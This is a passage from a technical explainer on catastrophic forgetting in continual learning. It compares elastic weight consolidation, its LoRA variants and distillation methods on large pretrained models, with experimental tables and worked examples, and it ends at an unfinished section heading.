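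The best $\lambda$ can depend on the length of the sequence. If every task has curvature 1 for some weight and the penalty multiplies the summed importances by $\lambda$, training on task $k$ moves the weight by a fraction $1/(1 + \lambda(k-1))$ of the distance to that task's minimum. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight moves 20% of the distance on the fifth task and 5% on the twentieth. With $\lambda = 4$, it moves 6% and 1.3%. A value that works well for five tasks can therefore restrict the weights too much for twenty, and someone who doesn't know how many tasks are coming can't adjust $\lambda$ for this in advance.

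Tuning on old data makes a method look better than it would in use. EWC still failed at class-incremental learning after van de Ven and Tolias's wide search, so this tuning doesn't explain those failures. The good results are less certain. On Atari games, for example, Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched for the penalty strength they used, and an agent that had to choose it in advance might have remembered or learned less.

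Using one value of $\lambda$ for every dataset is a partial solution. Zheng and colleagues tried values from 10 to $10^{10}$ on CIFAR-100 and DomainNet and found that $10^7$ worked well on both. They then used it for all four of their image datasets, and EWC-LoRA had the highest final accuracy on three.

The exception was ImageNet-R, where the fixed $\lambda$ may have been too high. EWC-LoRA kept 95.6% of its peak accuracy on old tasks, more than the other three LoRA methods compared. But its accuracy on each new task was only 93.2% of what a model trained on that task alone reached, the lowest of the four. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's difficulty, and say that such data need careful allocation of the low-rank space. A smaller $\lambda$ might also have helped, but choosing it would have required looking at the results.

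A fixed $\lambda$ also works only while the Fisher calculation stays the same. When Zheng and colleagues switched from the empirical Fisher to the exact version with 500 examples, the best $\lambda$ fell from $10^7$ to $10^5$. Final accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 tasks hardly changed, at 87.91% and 88.28%.

A user without old data can still tune $\lambda$ on the new task alone. They can start with a very large $\lambda$, train, and compare performance on the new task with that of an unprotected copy. If it is worse by more than a chosen tolerance, they lower $\lambda$ and try again. In the first two-weight example, the new loss was 0.50 at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.016 at $\lambda = 1$, so a user who accepts a new loss of up to 0.05 would reject 10 and stop at 1. The old loss there happens to be 0.16, compared with 5.05 for plain gradient descent. But the procedure never measures the old loss, so if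 the tasks conflict, the user keeps lowering $\lambda$ until the network learns the new task, however much of the old one it forgets.

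## Does EWC work on large pretrained models?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed EWC for a network that one team trains from start to finish. That team can easily store a second copy of the weights, and it still has the old data when the old task ends. With a large pretrained model, every extra copy takes up gigabytes, and the people who adapt the model usually never had its training data.

### What the extra copies cost

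A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight. EWC also stores each weight's old value and its Fisher information, which take up another 14 gigabytes each, for a total of 42 gigabytes. Zheng and colleagues give this tripling of memory as a reason EWC is hard to apply to pretrained models.

Even without EWC, training stores a gradient for every weight as well as the weight itself, and the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each. With all numbers at 16 bits, a full training run takes 56 gigabytes of memory without EWC and 84 with it. That 50% increase is still enough to require more or larger processors.

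Computing the Fisher also takes longer. A language model makes a separate prediction at every position in a text, and every entry in its vocabulary is a possible label. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the exact Fisher would need 50 million gradients for one text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers use the faster versions, and some still find them too slow. *When to Review* (2026), a study of spaced repetition for language models, tests EWC on small image and tabular networks but not on language models, because it requires significantly more computation. Recycling the optimiser's squared gradients, as *Fishers for Free?* proposes, would avoid the extra pass over the data, but downloaded models seldom include them.

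### Stand-ins for the missing data

Without the original training data, the user has to compute the importances on other data, which then serves as the old task. If that data is a set of English exam questions, weights that matter only for writing computer code will get low importances, and new training can change them with little penalty.

General text is the broadest choice of data for estimating the Fisher. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, estimated it from 50,000 general documents, largely from the web. They then trained TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, on 4 billion tokens of medical text. Their method uses the Fisher to choose which medical documents to train on, and they compared it with an EWC penalty and with replay of general text. The table gives, in points, the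 average change in accuracy on two sets of medical questions and the average drop on five general tests.

| Method | Medical questions | Drop on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random medical documents | +0.2 | 3.5 |
| Replay of general text | −2.6 | 0.9 |
| EWC | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Documents chosen with the Fisher | +5.5 | 0.4 |

EWC prevented more than half of the forgetting. Its medical score differed from the score with random documents by only 0.6 points, and each score has a margin of error of two to four points, although Zhao and colleagues write that EWC severely impaired learning of the new domain. The model's perplexity on medical text also suggests that the impairment was small. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so a value of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell from 9.5 to 7.6 with random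 documents and to 7.8 with EWC.

A language model can also generate its own substitute for the pretraining data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift in the model's behaviour on its pretraining data, and reports that replaying text the model generated reduces forgetting effectively, even if the model has since been trained to follow instructions. Most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task, and the method needed the model to have enough spare capacity.

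Text generated by the model itself would suit EWC as well. If the model samples each token from its own predictions, the "correct" next token is a label drawn from the model, so the empirical Fisher formula gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher. The text would still cover only what the model tends to write without prompting, so rare skills would get little protection.

### The penalty that fades

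EWC can appear to do nothing on a pretrained model if its penalty weight, λ, is too small. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Mitigating the Diminishing Effect of Elastic Weight Consolidation*, trained BERT, a pretrained language model with about 110 million weights, on two tasks in a row. In the first, MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the second, FEVER, it judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. With any λ from 1 to 10⁴, EWC did nothing to prevent forgetting of MNLI. It began to help at 10⁵, and average accuracy peaked at 10⁷.

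The cause is the size of the Fisher values, which shrink as training on the old task converges. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi found that 85.9% of the non-zero values were below 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose all 110 million weights have a Fisher value of 10⁻¹⁰ and each moves by 0.001. With λ = 1, the penalty is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is negligible next to a loss of a few tenths. With λ = 10⁷, it is 0.055, which is large enough to affect training.

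The storage format can make this worse. Standard 16-bit half precision cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so it would round most of these importances to zero. Zhao and colleagues used bfloat16, another 16-bit format that can represent much smaller numbers.

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi proposed two ways to rescale the penalty. REWC takes the square root of the whole sum, and AEWC replaces the squares with absolute values:

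$$\text{REWC: } \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \text{AEWC: } \lambda \sum_i G_i\,|\theta_i - \theta^*_i|$$

$G_i$ is the average size of the slope for weight $i$, without squaring, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the derivative finite at the start. In the example with 110 million weights, slopes of size 10⁻⁵ give the same Fisher value of 10⁻¹⁰. With λ = 1, the REWC penalty is about 10⁻⁴ (ignoring ε) and the AEWC penalty is 1.1.

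The table shows test accuracy after both tasks, in per cent, at the λ that gave the best average on separate validation data.

| Method | Best λ | MNLI (old) | FEVER (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | – | 74.9 | 88.2 |
| EWC with equal importances | 0.01 | 75.9 | 88.0 |
| EWC | 10⁷ | 79.3 | 86.3 |
| REWC | 10³ | 78.7 | 86.8 |
| AEWC | 1 | 78.7 | 87.2 |
| Joint training | – | 83.9 | 87.8 |

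EWC recovers about half of the lost accuracy on MNLI, and the rescaled versions do about as well. So the new formulas make a good λ easier to find but don't make the method more effective. Multiplying every Fisher value by 10⁷ has the same effect as raising λ by that factor. REWC's square root over the whole sum doesn't change the relative importance of the weights either, so the empirical Fisher still counts well-fitted examples for little.

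AEWC changes the method more than the scores suggest. EWC pulls a weight back harder the further it moves from its old value. AEWC's absolute penalty pulls equally hard at any distance, so a weight stays exactly where it is unless the new task's gradient on it is larger than $\lambda G_i$.

EWC helped less on other pairs of datasets. In one case, BERT learned FEVER and then VitaminC, a harder fact-checking dataset in which nearly identical evidence can lead to opposite verdicts. Its final accuracy on FEVER was 75.8% with fine-tuning, 78.2% with EWC and 87.5% with joint training.

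The EWC penalty can also become negligible without pretraining. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), the penalty was only about 10⁻⁴ of the data loss when the Fisher was computed on a converged network. The developers instead computed the Fisher at the tenth epoch, while the gradients were still large. Raising λ by a factor of 10,000 would have made the two terms about equal while keeping the importances based on the final weights, which are the ones the penalty protects.

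### Teaching Gemma 2 Lithuanian

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to every weight of the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, a Google language model that handles English much better than Lithuanian. They trained it on a tenth of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a large collection of web pages, with λ set to 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹².

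They did not have Gemma's training data, so they computed the Fisher on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They then tested the models on seven benchmarks, each in English and Lithuanian. One was MMLU itself, and the others covered school science, mathematics, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

Without a penalty, accuracy dropped sharply. With EWC, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks, and its Lithuanian accuracy improved on all but the reading and truthfulness tests. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that EWC helped in Lithuanian by protecting the weights that hold subject knowledge. That is plausible, since a model that has forgotten how to do arithmetic will fail a mathematics question in any language.

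The effect is clearest in mathematics. CulturaX contains little mathematical text, and earlier work found that a different model lost its mathematical ability after training on the same Lithuanian text. Gemma 2 kept its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, only when λ was above about 10⁶.

At very large values of λ, the model avoided forgetting only because it learned almost nothing. At λ = 10¹², its accuracy was almost the same as before training. Šliogeris and colleagues also used a second model, known for its good Lithuanian grammar, to score the fluency of the answers. Fluency was good below 10⁹ and tended to get worse as λ increased. The useful range therefore seems to lie between about 10⁶ and 10⁹, but they tested no values in between.

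Šliogeris and colleagues used MMLU both to compute the importances and to test the model, so the English MMLU score is not independent evidence of what EWC preserves. The other six benchmarks are independent, but most also consist of short questions with a correct answer, and none tests long-form writing or programming. The researchers say that using MMLU to estimate the Fisher information still needs a theoretical justification.

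They also did not compare EWC with any other method. An equal penalty on every weight might have preserved English just as well, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the MMLU importances matter. They tried the different λ values on the same benchmarks they report.

### A penalty on the product

LoRA avoids much of the memory use by freezing the large weight matrices and training only two small factors, $A$ and $B$. The obvious way to add EWC is to compute separate importances for $A$ and $B$. *GAIN* (2026) includes a test of this kind on GPT-2 Large, a language model with about 770 million weights, which learned several text domains in turn. Plain LoRA lowered the error measure by 24.3% on new domains and raised it by 11.7% on earlier ones. With EWC added at λ = 10³, the measure rose by only 3.3% on earlier domains. At λ = 10⁵, it fell by 11.7% on earlier domains, but by only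 14.7% on new ones.

Zheng and colleagues argue that separate penalties on $A$ and $B$ measure the wrong quantity, because the model uses only the product $AB$. Suppose each factor is a single number, with $a = b = 1$, and the Fisher information of the product is $f$. For small changes, the importance of $a$ is $b^2 f = f$, and the importance of $b$ is also $f$.

If training lowers $a$ to 0.9 and raises $b$ to 1.1, the product changes from 1 to 0.99. A penalty on the product is 0.00005$f$, but the separate penalties add up to 0.01$f$, 200 times as much. If both factors rise to 1.1, the product becomes 1.21. The penalty on the product is then 0.022$f$, but the separate penalties again add up to 0.01$f$, less than half as much. The separate penalties leave out the interaction between the two factors, just as EWC's diagonal approximation leaves out the interaction between any two weights.

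Separate penalties also have a problem at the start, because LoRA usually sets one factor to zero to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Changing the other factor then has no effect on the output, so all its importances are zero. Zhao and colleagues ran into this with their own method and trained the factors briefly before measuring anything.

Zheng and colleagues' method, EWC-LoRA, penalises the product:

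$$L(A, B) = L_{\text{new}}(A, B) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\big((AB)_{ij}\big)^2$$

$F_{ij}$ is the stored importance of the entry of the full weight matrix in row $i$ and column $j$. The method works as follows.

1. Set all the stored importances $F$ to zero.
2. For each new task, set $A$ to zero and $B$ to random values, and freeze the weight matrix $W$.
3. Train $A$ and $B$ on the new task with the penalty.
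4. Compute the squared gradients with respect to the full matrix on the task's data. Multiply the stored importances by 0.9 and add the new ones.
5. Add $AB$ to $W$, then discard the task's data.

The factors start each task with a product of zero, so $AB$ is the change in the weights since the last task. EWC-LoRA therefore doesn't need a copy of the old weights. For a 7-billion-weight model in which LoRA adapts every matrix, it would store 28 gigabytes of weights and importances between tasks instead of 42. Training needs gradients and Adam's running averages only for the small factors. Only step 4 needs gradients for the full matrices, and a program can process them one layer at a time.

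Storage is large but stays the same however many tasks the model learns, whereas methods that keep a LoRA module for each task need more storage for each new task. In the vision model that Zheng and colleagues used, a 768-by-768 weight matrix needs 589,824 importance values, and a rank-10 LoRA module for it has 15,360 numbers. Separate modules would take up less space until the model had learned about 38 tasks.

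### What EWC-LoRA gains

The image tests used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. After pretraining, it learned each dataset as a class-incremental series of tasks, ten for three of the datasets and five for DomainNet. ImageNet-A contains photographs that image classifiers often mislabel. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
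|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 82.99 | 69.79 | 64.87 | 40.01 |
| SD-LoRA | 86.77 | 71.27 | 72.93 | 55.23 |
| CL-LoRA | 87.65 | 71.06 | 78.72 | 57.62 |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.91 | 73.46 | 72.86 | 59.89 |
| Joint training | 92.82 | 76.84 | 81.69 | 65.01 |

EWC-LoRA closes about half of the gap between plain LoRA and joint training on the first three datasets and about 80% of it on ImageNet-A. It beats CL-LoRA by only 0.26 points on CIFAR-100, which is less than the variation between runs, and trails it by almost six points on ImageNet-R.

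On CIFAR-100, separate EWC penalties on the two LoRA factors scored 86.41%, 3.4 points above plain LoRA and 1.5 below a penalty on their product. So most of the gain comes from having an EWC penalty at all. The penalty on the product needed about 6 gigabytes of extra memory during training, compared with about 4 for the separate penalties, and added nine seconds to the roughly ten minutes that plain LoRA took for each task.

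They also tried a Fisher computed once, before any training, on all the data the model was going to learn. This scored 83.87%, hardly better than no penalty. Zheng and colleagues say this is because such a Fisher includes directions that belong to the frozen weights, but their own derivation shows that the gradients with respect to the full matrix and to the update are identical. A more likely cause is that the importances describe the model before it had learned any of the tasks. This result is not evidence against the fixed Fisher in the Gemma study, which aimed to protect abilities the model already had.

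The decay factor made little difference in single runs on CIFAR-100. Accuracy stayed between 87.5% and 88.2% for every value from 0.3 to 1, and was 86.63% when the method kept only the latest task's importances.

On language tasks, the models learned to sort encyclopedia entries, product reviews, questions and news by category or rating, one dataset at a time, in three different orders. With T5-large, which has roughly 800 million weights, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.39% accuracy and O-LoRA, which steers each task's update away from the directions earlier tasks used, averaged 75.01%. With a Llama model of 1 billion weights, EWC-LoRA scored 63.08%, TreeLoRA 60.30% and O-LoRA 60.01%. The comparison includes neither plain LoRA nor joint training, so it doesn't show how much forgetting EWC-LoRA prevented.

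Zheng and colleagues name two limits, difficult datasets such as ImageNet-R and importances that go out of date. When they recomputed the importances for old tasks after each new task, the overall size fluctuated around its original value, while the pattern drifted further from the original. The ranking of the weights changed much less, so EWC-LoRA's importances still roughly indicated which weights mattered, but became less accurate about how much.

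A third limit matters more for language models. The stored importance values for the weights start at zero, so nothing protects the pretrained model while it learns its first task. The tests measure performance only on tasks learned after pretraining, not whether the model kept its general abilities.

### How much forgetting is left to prevent?

Pretraining alone did not reduce forgetting in an experiment by Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022), even though pretrained features already suit many tasks. In *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, they trained the same small residual network on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, once from scratch and once after pretraining on ImageNet. Without protection against forgetting, the network scored 8.6% from scratch and 8.5% with pretraining.

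Pretraining made penalties on weight changes much more effective. When added to a distillation loss, EWC reached 22.7% accuracy from scratch and 31.1% with pretraining. An equal penalty on changes to every weight, which Smith and colleagues call L2, reached 21.6% and 35.6%. Pretraining hardly changed the amount of forgetting, but the network learned new tasks much better. Smith and colleagues explain that features that are already useful don't have to change much, so strong penalties interfere less with learning.

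The equal penalty beat EWC by even more in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Smith and colleagues trained only the matrices that control attention, the operation that combines information from different image patches. After ten tasks on ImageNet-R, final accuracy was 48.93% with no penalty, 64.66% with EWC, 76.06% with the equal penalty and 77.13% with joint training.

They attribute this to EWC having no importances until the first task ends, whereas the equal penalty protects the pretrained weights from the beginning. EWC's importances also reflect only past tasks. A weight that the first task didn't need gets a weak penalty, even if it holds a pretrained feature that a later task will need. The equal penalty preserves such features by keeping every weight near its starting value.

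Tuning may explain part of the gap. EWC scored lower in this test because it learned new classes less well, even though it forgot slightly less than the equal penalty, so a smaller λ might have helped. Results for equal penalties also vary between studies. Zheng and colleagues found that one scored 83.02% on CIFAR-100, the same as plain LoRA, and Kruengkrai and Yamagishi found that one recovered only a point on MNLI. An equal penalty may help less with LoRA because LoRA already restricts how far the weights can move.

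In *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* (2024), Thede, Roth and colleagues froze a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and trained only an output layer on ten tasks. This scored 83.1% on CIFAR-100 and 66.0% on ImageNet-R, about the same as plain LoRA in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained the same kind of model differently, but it suggests that when a model's features adapt without protection, forgetting roughly cancels the gains from learning.

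Training very few parameters also works well. It limits how much the model can change, which reduces forgetting without needing the Fisher information. Thede and colleagues added five trainable vectors (3,840 values) to the input of the frozen model and trained them along with the output layer. Accuracy was 87.0% on CIFAR-100 and 72.1% on ImageNet-R, within a point of EWC-LoRA on both. Across nine datasets, forgetting grew steadily with the number of trainable values. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R was highest with about 190 to 19,000 trainable values.

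With each method at its best setting, adding EWC still raised accuracy from 86.96% to 87.43% on CIFAR-100, from 73.03% to 75.28% on ImageNet-R, and from 61.39% to 61.64% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Only the gain on ImageNet-R was larger than the variation between runs. EWC also allowed good results with more trainable values, so the user could choose their number less carefully.

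Zheng and colleagues' results with different ranks fit this account. On ImageNet-R, extra capacity lowered plain LoRA's score from 68.43% at rank 1 to 66.05% at rank 16. With the penalty, the same increase in rank raised EWC-LoRA's score from 70.37% to 72.10%.

How a model was pretrained also affects how much it forgets. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares language models with 60 million weights, some pretrained with the usual optimiser and others with one that favours weights where small changes barely raise the loss. After further training with EWC on code and music, the models pretrained with the second optimiser had a consistently better balance between learning and forgetting. In a flatter region, weights can move further before they damage the old task, so the same EWC penalty does less harm to new learning.

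Language models can forget almost everything when the old task consists of specific facts. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model 100 sets of questions and answers in a row. With plain fine-tuning, the model retained 1.2% of the answers. It retained 8.1% with the best single method and 34.9% with a combination of generated replay, distillation, a weight penalty and merged LoRA updates. Pretrained features help a model recognise a new class of images, but it cannot use them to work out which arbitrary answer goes with which question.

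General abilities decline less. After Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights, on 10 billion tokens of randomly chosen medical text, its scores on five general tests fell by an average of 2.5 points, including 3.6 on MMLU. TinyLlama had lost 3.5 points on its own set of tests. EWC therefore has a few points to recover in a model the size of Llama 3.1, but there is little evidence that it can. Zhao and colleagues ran EWC on TinyLlama but not on Llama 3.1. EWC did no better than fine-tuning on Wiest's language model, which has 3 billion weights and is larger than Gemma 2.

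## Does distillation work on large pretrained models, and how does it compare with EWC?

LwF needs no old data, so it looks better suited than EWC to a downloaded language model. The user freezes a copy of the model as the teacher, trains the original on new text, and penalises it when its predictions on that text differ from the teacher's.

### One vocabulary for everything

At every position in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let $p_0$ be the frozen copy's probabilities, $p_\theta$ those of the model in training, and $d_t$ the token at position $t$ of a new document. The LwF loss becomes

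$$L = \sum_t \left[ -\log p_\theta(d_t) + \beta \sum_v p_0(v) \log \frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)} \right]$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and all the probabilities depend on the tokens before position $t$. The second term is the KL divergence from the old predictions, and $\beta$ does the job of LwF's $\lambda_o$.

Some of LwF's difficulties disappear with pretrained language models because every task uses the same vocabulary. There is no new output head with random weights to warm up, and no head to choose at test time. There are also no new tokens whose logits could rise unchecked, because all tokens have been trained against one another since pretraining.

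But sharing one output layer creates a conflict. When LwF learns wolves and bears, the correct new label goes to one head and the old answers for dog, fox and cat go to another, so the network can match both. In a language model, both terms act on the same probabilities. Setting the slope of the loss at one position to zero gives

$$p_\theta(v) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[v = d_t] + \beta\, p_0(v)}{1 + \beta}$$

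where $\mathbb{1}[v = d_t]$ is 1 for the document's own token and 0 for all others. Suppose a news story reports that a company has moved to Oslo, and the old model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.02 and "Paris" 0.90. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is lowest at 0.91 for Oslo and 0.08 for Paris. With $\beta = 1$ it is lowest at 0.51 and 0.45. The KL term resists the change most at exactly the tokens where the document has something new to teach.

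Coverage is a bigger problem for language models than for image classifiers. A few thousand documents touch only a small part of what a language model can do, and the KL term doesn't measure changes in the rest. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources the teacher needs among the reasons distillation is hard to scale to language models. For a model with 7 billion weights, keeping a copy to act as teacher takes 14 gigabytes, half of what EWC adds. Recording the teacher's outputs beforehand, as Li and Hoiem did, would take more space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 2 bytes per probability, the outputs for a million tokens of text would take 100 gigabytes.

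### A KL term on new documents

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested a KL term of this kind on Llama 3.1 and three Qwen models. Each model trained on 5,000 invented news stories that change facts about people and organisations, then answered 500 multiple-choice questions about them. The researchers measured forgetting with general tests, including instruction following, hard mathematics problems and Python programming.

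In the table, each cell gives the average score on those three tests, then the score on the news questions, both in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | With KL term, β = 0.1 | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 60.3 / 26.4 | 48.1 / 44.6 | 58.6 / 37.4 | 58.1 / 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 69.7 / 15.5 | 53.3 / 40.9 | 57.5 / 40.1 | 66.0 / 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.8 / 20.1 | 48.1 / 35.1 | 47.3 / 33.7 | 55.7 / 31.0 |
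| Qwen3, 8 billion | 83.1 / 16.3 | 73.9 / 35.4 | 76.0 / 30.8 | 85.1 / 29.9 |

On the smallest model, the KL term prevented about 85% of the forgetting but lowered the score on the news questions by seven points. It prevented about a quarter of the forgetting on the two larger Qwen models and none on Llama. When Llama was trained on a second collection, of 3,226 biomedical documents, it did worse on all three old skills with the KL term than without it. On the three larger models, LoRA preserved more of the old skills than the KL term did, even though it has no term for preserving old behaviour.

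The KL term might have done better with tuning. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried only $\beta = 0.1$, which they call relatively strong by the standards of earlier work. If their term has the form above, it still sets the target for the document's own token at 91% or more, so it restrains training only weakly. They also gave every method the learning rate that produced the best score on the new questions. Plain fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 at a lower rate scored 67.9 on the old skills and 36.3 on the news, which is ten points higher on the old skills and four points lower on the news than the KL term at the higher rate.

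The pattern of the losses suggests another reason for the weak results. Fine-tuning did the most damage to mathematics, programming and instruction-following, the skills that improve most during post-training, which is the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Across the general tests, the correlation between what a model had gained in post-training and what it then lost was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the models, and 0.56 for Qwen3. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained state. News stories are typical of pretraining text, so the teacher's predictions on them probably reveal little about how it follows instructions, and matching those predictions protects little of that skill.

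### Learning through the KL term

The same researchers then dropped the ordinary loss and trained on the KL term alone. Their method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), cuts each document at a sentence boundary. The teacher, still a frozen copy of the original model, predicts the next sentence from everything before the cut. The model in training predicts the same sentence without that context, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

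Suppose the first sentence reports the move to Oslo, and the second mentions the number of staff at the Oslo office. The teacher gives "Oslo" a high probability in the second sentence because the first is in its context. To match it, the student has to make "Oslo" more likely for this company without seeing the first sentence, which in effect stores the fact in its weights. Where the earlier sentences don't affect the prediction, the two models already agree and there is nothing to learn. This training uses no labels, so a new label can't conflict with the old answer.

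For each method, the researchers picked the learning rate with the best news score among those where none of the three old skills dropped by more than about five points.

| Model | Fine-tuning, news score | DiSC, news score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 36.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 32.6 | 37.4 |

DiSC also scored higher on the biomedical questions with all four models, though with two of them the gain was only about one point, or two questions out of 209. On programming, however, it scored about five points below this gentler fine-tuning with the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and with Llama. Still, DiSC learned more than fine-tuning under the same limit on forgetting, whereas adding the KL term never clearly achieved that.

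### Distilling on the model's own writing

LwF's weak point is the text on which it compares the two models, but a language model can generate its own text for the comparison. One recent method, re-invocation, first fine-tunes the model with no protection against forgetting. It then gives the fine-tuned model general-purpose prompts, lets it write responses, and trains it to match the original model's predictions on those responses. This applies LwF's idea after fine-tuning, on text unrelated to the new task.

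In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used re-invocation as a baseline for their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). SDFT needs a set of prompts, each with a demonstration, meaning an example of a good response.

1. The model reads a prompt, without the demonstration, and writes a response.
2. A teacher reads the same prompt with the demonstration added, then the response from step 1, and gives its probabilities for every token in it.
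3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher is the same model with a demonstration added to its prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 solved 42% of cases without the demonstration and all of them with it, which is unsurprising because the demonstration contains the answer. More importantly, the teacher stayed close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 from it, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

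Each cell below gives the average score on six general tests, then the score on the new task, in per cent.

| New task | Before training | Fine-tuning | Re-invocation | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 65.5 / 32.1 | 53.4 / 66.2 | 60.2 / 66.0 | 64.5 / 70.2 |
| Tool use | 65.5 / 42.9 | 56.0 / 63.2 | 63.7 / 63.1 | 65.4 / 70.6 |
| Medical questions | 65.5 / 30.1 | 60.2 / 35.5 | 62.6 / 35.6 | 65.4 / 40.2 |

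Re-invocation restored between 45% and 81% of the lost general ability and left the new task's score almost unchanged. Comparing this result with the KL term on news stories gives good evidence that the choice of text matters more than the distillation itself. General prompts elicit the old skills and have no new labels that could conflict with the old answers.

SDFT did better on both counts but still caused some forgetting. After training on the science questions, its instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, compared with 35.3% after fine-tuning. For each baseline, Shenfeld and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths and kept the setting that did best on the new task, which probably makes fine-tuning appear to cause more forgetting than it has to.

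They also tried LwF's choice of teacher, the frozen original model. Training was stable, but the model learned the new task less well because the teacher never improved. Using the current model as its own teacher made training diverge. A running average of the model's recent weights worked best, and the main results use it.

SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and takes four times as long, because the model has to write a response for each prompt. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the science questions, SDFT did worse than fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. Since the teacher is only the same model with a hint, SDFT struggles to teach behaviour the model does not already show. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to get a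 model to write out its reasoning if it did not already do so.

### What the teacher passes on

SDFT kept its earlier skills over a sequence of three tasks, but SDPO, a closely related method, did not. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback on the model's attempt. The paper reported that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that beat the group's average.

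Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared SDPO and GRPO by training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first task, SDPO with a frozen teacher had raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO had raised it to 44.7%. After the fourth, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, far below the starting model's. A version of SDPO whose teacher followed the model's weights more closely collapsed to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

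Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to SDPO's use of every token of every response as a target, which reinforces any quirk in the teacher's predictions many times. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, the quirk also feeds into the next round of targets. After training on mathematics alone, performance fell most on tasks somewhat similar to mathematics. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 62.9% to 58.7% with SDPO but was 62.8% with GRPO. Performance mostly improved on tasks that were very similar to mathematics or very different from it.

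*OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varied the teacher and trained pretrained Qwen models on mathematics by ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or distillation on the model's own responses. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3. The accuracy columns show the change in points from the starting model, on mathematics and on seven tests of other abilities. The last two columns show how far the model's predictions moved on each kind of text, measured as 100 times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

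| Training | Mathematics | Other abilities | Change in predictions, mathematics | Change in predictions, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +16.00 | −2.83 | 6.92 | 2.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | +14.07 | +0.75 | 3.46 | 0.23 |
| Distillation from its fine-tuned copy | +13.02 | −4.14 | 6.67 | 2.57 |
| Distillation from its reinforcement-trained copy | +14.16 | +0.75 | 3.79 | 0.28 |
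| Distillation from a larger pretrained model | +0.24 | −1.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both copies started from the same weights as the student, and in both cases the student trained on its own responses. Yet one student forgot more than with plain fine-tuning and the other forgot nothing, so training on self-generated text is not enough to prevent forgetting. The student picks up its teacher's behavior, including the side effects of the teacher's own training. LwF's teacher is the old model, which has no such side effects but cannot teach the student anything new.

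### Does a change in predictions foretell forgetting?

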